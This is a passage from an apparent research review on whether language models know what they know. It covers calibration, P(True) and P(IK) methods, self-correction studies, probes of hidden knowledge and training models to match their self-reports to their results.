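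Whether stated confidence or the token score has the higher AUROC depends on the prompt. The better method changed between the bare question and the original prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the difference was statistically clear under both. The token score's calibration errors look identical in the two conditions, but they are in opposite directions. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question, where it was mostly too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was too high in all 20 combinations.

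Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else, which was enough to eliminate the AUROC advantage of stated confidence. Asking for a probability as well moved the result only a little further. A likely reason is that an assistant model would normally answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives a low probability to starting with "vitreous humour", however well it knows the answer.

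When Kim and Kang turned two of the question sets into lettered multiple choice, the AUROC effect shrank to 0.043 on average and the better method never changed. That fits Kadavath and colleagues' argument for lettered options. It also means that readers can learn little from a study's conclusion about "token probabilities" for written answers unless the study includes the whole prompt. Kim and Kang tested only short answers, without reasoning, and mostly small models, although the effect also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

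### Before and after reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a researcher can ask for a confidence before it or after it. These are a prospective and a retrospective judgment, and *CALIBER* (2026) writes them as two different probabilities:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{question, reasoning, answer})$$

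Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in six attempts out of ten. The best estimate before an attempt is 60%, which has an average Brier score of 0.24. After seeing the attempts, a perfect judge would give 100% to the six right ones and 0% to the four wrong ones, for a Brier score of 0. The improvement wouldn't mean the first estimate was bad.

Real models gain much less than this. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that closed and open models state before and after answering, with 1,800 samples per subject area. The later estimate was better in nearly all settings, usually by a modest amount. The largest gains were in mathematics, where the working can expose a mistake that isn't apparent from the question alone.

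Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, ran a similar test on nine recent models, with 100 reasoning problems in text, code and images. Before a model solved each problem, they asked it to score from 0 to 1 whether it felt that it knew the answer, and told it not to calculate anything. The model gave a second score along with its answer.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
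|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

Before attempting any problems, most of these models could rank them fairly well by how likely they were to solve each one, but the probabilities they gave were far off. MiniMax M2.7 solved 27 of the 100 problems, so answering 50% every time would have given a calibration error of 0.23, well below the error of its own estimates. Trinity solved only 4, so its error of 0.584 must be almost entirely overconfidence. Its AUROC, which measures ranking, rests on those four successes and could easily be due to luck. Five of the seven models ranked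 the problems better after answering, and two ranked them worse. The later scores weren't independent of the earlier ones, because each model saw its first score again when solving the problem.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model of the nine to pass all of the study's thresholds, with calibration errors of 0.132 before and 0.112 after. It also solved the most problems, 58, which makes its calibration errors harder to compare with those of the other models. If two models state 90% on every question and one gets 60% right and the other 80%, their calibration errors are 0.30 and 0.10. The second model's error is lower because it knows more, even though it has shown no more insight into what it knows.

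Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, looked for this problem in comparisons between open models with their reasoning mode switched on and off. Earlier studies had often found reasoning models better calibrated on reasoning-heavy tasks. Yang and colleagues recomputed such comparisons with accuracy matched, either by keeping only the questions that both modes got right or both got wrong, or by keeping every question and reweighting the right and wrong answers until both modes had the same accuracy. With stated confidence, the mode that had looked better calibrated came out worse in up to half of the comparisons under the first method and up to 60% under the second. Some reversals must come from gaps that were already close to zero, but when the researchers resampled the questions, the typical reversal held up about 92% of the time. So a good part of the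 apparent calibration benefit of reasoning comes from higher accuracy.

Some evidence also suggests that the confidence a model states after reasoning still depends mostly on the question. When Sonnet 4.6 made several attempts at the same problem, its confidence after reasoning barely changed, with a median standard deviation of 0.048 within a problem, compared with 0.270 across problems. If its confidence depended on the particular answer, it should differ between right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which varies the length of the reasoning through the prompt, proposes that stated confidence is generated text like any other and may follow the fluency of the reasoning before it.

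### Sorting questions by difficulty

A researcher can also ask the model to rank questions instead of giving numbers. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave 15 models 250 groups of four MMLU questions, together with their answers, and told each model to sort every group from easiest to hardest for itself. Each model also answered every question alone in a separate session. The true order put correctly answered questions before wrongly answered ones, and within each kind, those that took fewer tokens came first. The score is the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing gets 50%.

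Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly using 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and gets question 4 wrong. The true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. If the model predicted 1, 4, 2, 3, it ordered four of the six pairs correctly and scores 67%.

Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Formatting may explain part of that difference, because answers in the wrong format counted as failures and small models produced more of them. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scored 73%, and o4-mini, which does, scored 67%. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four non-reasoning models averaged 68.7%, even though the reasoning models did better on the questions themselves (88.2% against 80.1%).

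Ezra and colleagues take this as evidence that models are poor at anticipating their own behaviour. The scoring weakens that conclusion because it mixes correctness with token count. At 88% accuracy, two questions drawn at random will differ in correctness only about 21% of the time ($2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12$). In the other 79% of pairs, the order depends on which answer took more tokens. A model could know exactly which questions it will get wrong and still score badly because it can't predict how much it will write. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier.

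A smaller experiment by the same group avoids this problem. They asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote factual questions that they could answer. One small Llama model proposed the capital of France, explaining that it might choose Berlin by mistake. The request is odd, since a model that can supply the correct answer has already shown that it knows it, and none of the models raised this objection. Still, a model with any knowledge of its own weaknesses should be able to write a harder question than one about the capital of France.

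### Missing knowledge or bad reporting

Prompting experiments are best at showing whether a self-assessment is good enough to use. Cao and colleagues fitted a small classifier to Sonnet 4.6's two confidence scores and used it to decide when the model should try a problem again. A separate step then picked one of the attempts. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, but it is less clear how much of that gain came from the confidence scores. In a check on 100 problems, the full system got 47.0%, the same number of retries assigned at random got 45.7%, and a single attempt got 44%. With so few problems, the uncertainty around each figure is far larger than the differences between them.

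A bad result is harder to interpret. Gemma 4's near-chance score before answering could mean that nothing in the model tracks whether it will succeed, or equally that something does but the written number doesn't reflect it. The AIME problems for which GPT-4.1 mini gave no readable confidence provide no evidence about its knowledge.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage, answer close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their output probabilities in a single run separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentage does. So at least part of the failure is in how the models report their confidence. However, the entropy may only reflect output consistency, which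 can be high for a wrong answer too.

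## Generating an answer compared with judging one

People can often recognise an answer they failed to recall, as in Hart's experiments. If language models are also better at judging answers than at producing them, a model could catch its own mistakes by checking its work. But checking will achieve little if the model's judgment depends only on whatever led it to the answer in the first place. Since 2022 researchers have compared the two abilities and reached conclusions that look contradictory.

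### Asking a model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues also used their true-or-false prompt on the model's own answers. They sampled one answer to a question at temperature 1, put it into a new prompt as the proposed answer, and read off P(True). They did this with trivia, arithmetic, passages with the last word missing, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval).

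The researchers expected a model to find it harder to judge its own answers than options written by people, because a model usually gives its own answers a fairly high probability, so even the wrong ones tend to be plausible. P(True) still separated right answers from wrong ones. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives a P(True) above 50% to 54 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Keeping only those 66 answers raises accuracy from 60% to 82%, but leaves 34 questions unanswered.

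The P(True) values themselves were poorly calibrated when the prompt contained only six general examples written by the researchers and none from the task being tested. Typical values were close to 50%, and nearly every arithmetic answer, right or wrong, got more than 50%. With twenty solved examples from the same task, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, judge one another's answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, probably because smaller models make more obvious mistakes. A strong model that gets the eye question wrong will more often say "aqueous humour" than "tears", and "aqueous humour" is harder to reject.

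### Five attempts, one verdict

On short answers, P(True) improved when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The prompt lists five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then judges whether the answer James Monroe is true or false. The correct answer is Jefferson, so Monroe should get a low P(True).

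The list of sampled answers lets the model compare Monroe with Jefferson instead of judging Monroe alone. But it also shows that Jefferson came up twice and Monroe once, so part of the gain may come from counting. Kadavath and colleagues noted the resemblance to self-consistency, a method that samples several answers and keeps the most common one, but their experiment can't separate the effect of counting from the effect of comparison. Counting is a rough measure of output consistency, so it would mislead the model when all five samples repeat the same mistake.

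The list helped less with mathematics problems and programs, where the model writes out a long solution. Matching answers are harder to count there, since two samples of "Thomas Jefferson" are identical but two correct programs for the same task may share almost no lines. Kadavath and colleagues separately sampled 200 answers per question and measured how spread out they were. For programs, the spread predicted success less well as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked.

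### Does judging improve faster than generating?

Filtering by P(True) raised accuracy more for larger models, and Kadavath and colleagues concluded that judging improves faster than generating. Part of this difference would appear even if larger models were no better at judging, because they start out more accurate. Keeping only the answers accepted by a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would raise accuracy from 5% to 14%, or from 50% to 75%. Other measures of self-evaluation also improved with size in almost all cases, so larger models probably are better judges, but the growing gain from filtering is weak evidence that judging improved faster than generating.

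Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested the claim more directly. They sampled several answers to each question and scored one at random to measure generation. They then showed the model all the candidates, asked it to pick the best, and scored its pick. Both scores use the same candidates, so any difference comes from the model's choice. They ran 14 models on mathematics problems, trivia, TruthfulQA and open-ended instructions.

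In 54 of 56 comparisons, the model's pick was not significantly better than a random one. Both exceptions were on trivia, where picking raised the accuracy of the largest Llama 2 base model from 53.2% to 56.4% and that of GPT-3.5 from 67.1% to 69.2%. The smallest Llama 2 base model fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The strongest models gained a little on nearly every test, and these gains may be real even where they were not statistically significant. GPT-4 Turbo had little room to improve on the mathematics problems, where it already scored 93.6%.

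Both sets of results can be correct, because filtering compares answers to different questions while picking compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. It gives every answer to the easy question a P(True) of 90% and every answer to the hard one 10%. Keeping only the answers above 50% raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and the AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. But all ten answers to each question have the same P(True), so the model can only pick among them at random. A high AUROC for P(True) may therefore show that a model can tell easy questions from hard ones without showing that it can tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question.

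### Contradicting one's own answer

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked what 7 + 8 was, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured generator-validator consistency, the share of cases in which a model's verdict matches the answer it gave.

If the test only asked a model whether its own answers were correct, a model that always said yes would score 100%. To prevent this, Li and colleagues randomly asked the model for a right or a wrong answer on some tasks, then checked whether its later verdict matched the request. On other tasks, they showed it two options in random order and checked whether it picked the one it had given as its answer. Random guessing would score about 50% on both kinds of task.

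GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, GPT-3.5 79.1%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%. Scores depended heavily on the task: GPT-4 reached 95.3% on trivia but 62.0% on a puzzle in which the model changes one number in a sum to reach a new total. In one example, the model must change 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 so that the total is 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works, and checking it takes only two multiplications and an addition.

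GPT-4's 95% score on trivia doesn't establish whether it would catch its real mistakes, because the wrong option was an answer it had written on request to be misleading.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming much more accurate. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B further on the cases where its answers and its judgments of them agreed. After three rounds, its consistency on trivia had risen from 79.9% to 96.4%, but its accuracy had risen only from 66.3% to 67.5% in answering and from 65.4% to 69.6% in judging. Accuracy rose much more on some other tasks, such as writing in line with an assigned persona.

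### Revising without outside help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so a model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. When the correct answer was not used in this way, accuracy fell.

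| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, after reviewing its answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that models can't properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. Poor judgment alone doesn't explain the drop, though, because a model that learned nothing from the review could keep its answer. Asking a model to look for problems seems to push it towards changing something. With Llama 2, three wordings of the request lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.0% to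 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% after one revision. The experiment therefore measures how a model reacts to implied criticism as well as how it judges its work.

Voting worked much better than reviewing. On the mathematics problems, taking the most common of three answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, and taking the most common of nine raised it to 88.2%. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, a later version of GPT-3.5 gained only 1.1 points on the same problems by picking from its own answers. The settings differed, but the contrast suggests that agreement among the answers contained information that the model didn't use when it chose among them.

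Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023. Later evidence is more favourable, at least for errors that the model did not make itself. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open models reliably corrected the errors within the same response, sometimes by acknowledging the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it.

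### Why a model's own mistakes are hard to catch

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compared real mistakes with supplied ones. They gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to the post-trained Gemma 3 27B and recorded its greedy answers and stated confidence. In a new prompt, they showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct, Y or N. They then asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

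For 1,929 of the questions they also had GPT-4o write three wrong answers, and asked Gemma to judge each of them.

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share accepted as correct |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Supplied, plausible | 31% |
| Supplied, on topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| Supplied, from an unrelated subject | 2% |

As in Kim and Kang's experiment, plausible wrong answers were the hardest to reject. But plausibility is probably not the only reason that Gemma accepted so many of its own mistakes. A model makes mistakes mainly on questions where it lacks the knowledge, whereas a wrong answer can be supplied for any question, and Gemma could answer about three quarters of them. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" and then accept it on review, while someone who knows it is Canberra will reject "Sydney". Gemma's corrections fit this explanation, because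 its replacements for supplied wrong answers were right 83 to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for its own wrong answers.

This helps explain why the studies disagree. Experiments tend to find that models judge supplied or planted errors well and their own errors poorly. Jiang and colleagues showed this effect within a single study. When they replaced the wrong candidate answers to trivia questions with correct answers to other questions, the models' picks beat random picks by a large margin.

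Jiang and colleagues also tested a possible cause in training. Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is more like generating an answer than judging one. Two Flan models, which learned partly by filling gaps in text, gained 4 to 6 points by picking among their own answers to trivia and TruthfulQA questions. But these models also had different training data, and the researchers were cautious about the cause.

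### A signal just after the answer

If a model judged an answer only by the probabilities that had produced it, it would almost always accept its own greedy answer, because those probabilities already favoured that answer. To reject the answer, the model needs other information. Kumaran and colleagues looked for this information in the model's internal activity at the line break straight after the answer in the checking prompt. Activity there can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check them, because a language model's activity at any position depends only on the text up to that position.

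Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's internal activity, mostly to predict what Gemma would do next. They compared the probe's predictions with the best they could make from other measures, such as the answer's probability, the stated confidence and the strength of the Y or N verdict. A later section covers probes that predict whether a statement is true.

| What they predicted | AUROC without internal activity | AUROC of the probe |
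|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma would change a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer would become right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The answer's probability barely predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC near 0.5. Stated confidence reached about 0.7, so it contained information that the answer's probability lacked. The probe did much better than either. Gemma's verdict was nearly settled before it was asked for one.

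These high figures concern Gemma's verdict, which was often wrong. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Gemma accepts most of its own wrong answers, so a probe can predict its verdict very accurately without reliably showing whether the answer is right.

The prediction about corrections is more informative about knowledge. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Stated confidence and the other outputs couldn't predict which of these were right, and the probe did only slightly better than chance. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, the probe scored 0.679 and the other measures 0.575.

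To test whether the model uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer in the checking prompt with an uninformative average. Gemma's d′ for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity only at the line break, in one middle layer, raised it to 0.89. Wiping the activity at the line break in an otherwise normal run had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

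They also argue that the signal is separate from general knowledge of the topic. They estimated the ground-truth P(IK) for each question from 20 samples, trained a second probe to predict it, and found the two probes' directions almost perpendicular. That is weak evidence, since two random directions in Gemma's 5,376 dimensions would be almost perpendicular too. A better argument is that adding the first probe to predictors that already included P(IK) improved predictions of whether Gemma would change its answer, from 0.919 to 0.958.

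Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. This gain may not come from self-correction, because the first prompt forbade reasoning and the second answers often contained some. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in earlier work on writing sentences with required words. Revision had seemed to help there, but a clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and revising then lowered the score to 75.1%.

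### Right answers that a model never writes

When a model corrects an answer without outside help, it must have had information that its first answer didn't express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure how much of this information there is. They define knowledge through ranking: a model knows a fact to the extent that it scores right answers above plausible wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of one right answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. Then

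$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*. The right answers are "Mary Shelley" and "Shelley", and the wrong ones are "Bram Stoker", "Lord Byron" and "Jane Austen". Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. If "Lord Byron" scores higher than "Shelley" but the right answer scores higher in the other five pairs, $K_q$ is 5/6, or about 0.83. The measure resembles AUROC, but it compares answers to one question at a time, so a model can't score well merely by telling easy questions from hard ones.

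Gekhman and colleagues compared external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with an internal score. The external scores were the probability of the answer's text, that probability corrected for length, and P(True). For the internal score, they trained a probe on about 2,000 other questions to predict whether an answer was correct. They say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than every external score.

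They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score did better for all three models, by 40% on average. A 40% gap would mean, for example, a $K$ of 0.84 instead of 0.60. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

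Part of the gap may arise because Gekhman and colleagues trained the internal score, but not the external scores, on answers marked right or wrong. This training could make the internal score more accurate even if it used little extra information.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong one. Some of these cases could be luck. If a question had nine distinct wrong answers, random scores would rank the right answer first 10% of the time. With more wrong answers, luck would explain fewer of these cases.

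These cases limit what a model can gain from judging its own samples. When Gekhman and colleagues picked the sampled answer with the highest internal score, accuracy rose by 12% relative to greedy decoding. They calculated that a further 40% gain was unavailable because the right answers that the probe would have ranked first never appeared among the samples. These cases also make it less clear what it means for a model to know an answer. The ground-truth P(IK) on such a question is at or near zero, so a model that said it couldn't answer would be forecasting accurately, even though its internal activity favoured the right answer.

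## Training a model to predict its own success, and testing it on new subjects

A model that reports its confidence badly may still contain the information needed to report it well. One way to check is to train the model on a long record of its own successes and failures until it can predict them. But a model trained on its trivia record may learn only that it is weak on opera and strong on football, which doesn't help it predict whether it will answer a medical question correctly. Researchers therefore also test these models under distribution shift, meaning on questions unlike the ones in training.

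### The P(IK) method

Kadavath and colleagues first tried training a model to write its chance of answering a question correctly, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They hoped that solved examples in the prompt would then help the model on new kinds of question, but saw no large gain in early experiments. They switched to a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal activity at a token into a probability. The method has six steps.

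1. Put ten solved trivia questions in front of a new one, so that the model answers in a format that a simple text comparison can mark.
2. Sample 30 answers at temperature 1 and mark each as right or wrong.
3. Make 30 copies of the question. Label one copy "I know" for each right answer and "I don't know" for each wrong one.
4. Run the copies through the model without any answer, and read the value head's probability at the last token.
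5. Adjust the head and the whole model to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label.
6. For a new question, read the head at the last token. That number is the model's P(IK).

No single copy carries the right target, since each label is all or nothing, but the 30 copies together do. If $k$ of $n$ answers are right, the average penalty for predicting $p$ is

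$$L(p) = -\frac{k}{n}\log p - \Bigl(1-\frac{k}{n}\Bigr)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{p - k/n}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope is zero only at $p = k/n$, which is the ground-truth P(IK). If the model names the vitreous humour in 20 of 30 attempts, a prediction of 0.67 gets the lowest penalty, 0.64, while a prediction of 0.9 gets 0.84. The target is imprecise because 30 samples estimate a true rate of 0.67 only to within about nine points either way. Kadavath and colleagues found they needed unusually large batches, of 7,680 labelled copies at a time, to train on such noisy labels.

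On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864.

### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues then applied the trivia-trained P(IK) to arithmetic, LAMBADA (passages with the last word missing), short Python functions, and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They trained a second version on every task except GSM8K. A question counts as known here if the model answers it correctly more than half the time.

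| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

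The trivia-trained version did better than guessing on every task, and it ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions. Yet its Brier score was worse on arithmetic than on trivia, because its estimates on new tasks were mostly too low. Like Model Y in the ten-question example, a model can rank its questions well and still underestimate its chances on all of them. A system that answered only when P(IK) was above 0.5 would then refuse arithmetic questions that the model can answer. Raising the estimates with a fitted curve would fix this, but fitting the curve requires marked arithmetic questions, which transfer is meant to make unnecessary.

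Ranking arithmetic questions well by the chance of answering them correctly is also weak evidence that a model knows about itself. The questions range from "4 plus 9" to "622 × 363 − 596", and anyone could guess that a language model is more likely to get the second one wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty by comparing two models, and found a small effect.

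LAMBADA had the worst calibration. P(IK) was low on nearly every passage, whether or not the model could complete it, and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on all four tasks fixed this, but the second version's scores on those tasks no longer measure transfer to a new subject.

GSM8K is the only task that neither version trained on. More varied training seems to help, as AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 to 0.752. The Brier score also fell, but this is harder to interpret because the model could rarely solve these problems. If it could solve one in ten, estimating 0 for every problem would score 0.10, better than either version. Calibration improved overall, but the estimates went from mostly too low to too high. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones.

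### Source texts and hints

Whether a model can answer a question depends on what is in the prompt and on what it remembers. When Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knew the answer, was 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though the model had been trained to predict P(IK) only on questions without source texts.

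Adding a relevant Wikipedia article also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, whose questions come with such articles. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. P(IK) can't reflect only how obscure a question is, because then it would have stayed low for the rodeo question even with the article. But an article about rodeos also contains words that match the question, so comparing P(IK) with and without a relevant article can't show whether it responds to the answer or to the matching words.

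The hint experiments deal with this better, because some of the hints were useless. In one GSM8K problem, a class needs 400 points for a trip, and the solver has to add up four pupils' points to find how many are missing. Adam has 50, Betty has 30% more than Adam, Tom has 30 fewer than Betty, and Martha has three times as many as Tom. The full hint shows that Betty has 65, Tom 35 and Martha 105, which makes 255 in total and leaves 145 missing. Kadavath and colleagues cut such hints off at different points and found that P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution.

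They also tried two kinds of bad hint. Some were solutions the model itself had written that ended in a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with correct hints, though they still partly fooled the model. Others were solutions to a different problem, and these lowered P(IK), which suggests that P(IK) does not simply rise whenever the prompt contains more worked mathematics. A wrong solution to the right problem is harder to tell from a correct one, because it names the same pupils and does similar sums, so the model has to check the working. The right P(IK) for a wrong solution also depends on how the model would use the hint. If it would copy the mistake, its P(IK) should be lower than with no hint.

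### Judging answers after a thousand examples

P(IK) training gave good estimates on the task it covered, but Kadavath and colleagues adjusted every parameter of a large model to get them. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) examined how much training is necessary, using open Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. These models judged answers already given, so their estimates are retrospective, like P(True).

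They compared three ways of training, on graded answers drawn from 16 collections of questions:

- A probe, here a small network that reads the model's last layer and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- The same network plus LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them.
- LoRA with a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct and reads the probability of "yes".

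On multiple-choice exam questions, the probe alone beat untrained methods. When the model had to write its own answers to the same questions, the probe fell behind, and LoRA with the prompt did best. Training on about 1,000 graded answers gave most of the benefit of training on 20,000. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions reduced the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but barely changed the AUROC.

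The training data had almost no social science, yet the trained models' confidence estimates were about as good on social science as on other subjects. The trained models also gave lower confidence than untrained models on questions with no answer. Training on written answers transferred to multiple choice better than the reverse, and a probe trained on multiple choice did badly on written answers. The training set was more varied than Kadavath and colleagues' trivia questions, though, so most of these shifts between training and testing are milder than going from trivia to Python. The exception is a set of coding tasks unlike the training data, where Kapoor and colleagues report that the estimates were still useful.

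Kapoor and colleagues then asked what the trained models had learned. A model could learn that answers on some topics are usually wrong, without judging the particular answer. The researchers compare this to listening to a friend, Alice, speak foreign languages. A listener with a table of her error rates in each language could recognise the language by its sound and look up the rate without understanding a word.

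To test this, they replaced the answers in the training set with wrong options but kept the original labels. If the model had correctly answered "vitreous humour", for example, the training example now shows "aqueous humour" but is still labelled "correct". The label can then be predicted only from the question, so the model is in effect learning P(IK). The model trained on these wrong answers did about as well as the probe that had seen the real answers, but much worse than LoRA trained on the real ones. A good part of the apparent ability to judge answers therefore comes from recognising which questions are hard, and the rest depends on the answer. The difficulty may not be specific to the model, since Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting Llama's own mistakes.

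### Rewarding a match between answers and self-reports

The methods so far leave the model's answers fixed and train something to predict whether they are correct. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the answers and the self-reports together. The model answers a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point if its answer is correct and another if its yes or no matches whether the answer was correct.

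| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

The point for a right answer keeps the model from earning full reward without trying to answer. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model replied "I don't know" to every question and also said that it didn't know, which counts as a perfect match.

Ordinary training can't easily pass a reward like this back through two separate conversations, so they used an evolution strategy. At each step they make $N$ copies of the model, add a random change $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of each, and total the points each copy earns. They then move the original weights $\theta$ towards the changes that scored well:

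$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\bigl(s_1\epsilon_1 + s_2\epsilon_2 + \dots + s_N\epsilon_N\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $s_i$ is copy $i$'s score relative to the others, negative for a below-average copy.

The score is a version of d′ in which $H$ is how often the model says "yes" on questions it gets right and $F$ is how often it says "yes" on questions it gets wrong. A simple match rate would mislead. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results 90.7% of the time, but it got 92.7% of the questions right, so always saying "yes" would have matched more often. Its d′ was 0.68, the lowest of the three commercial models tested.

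| Model | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

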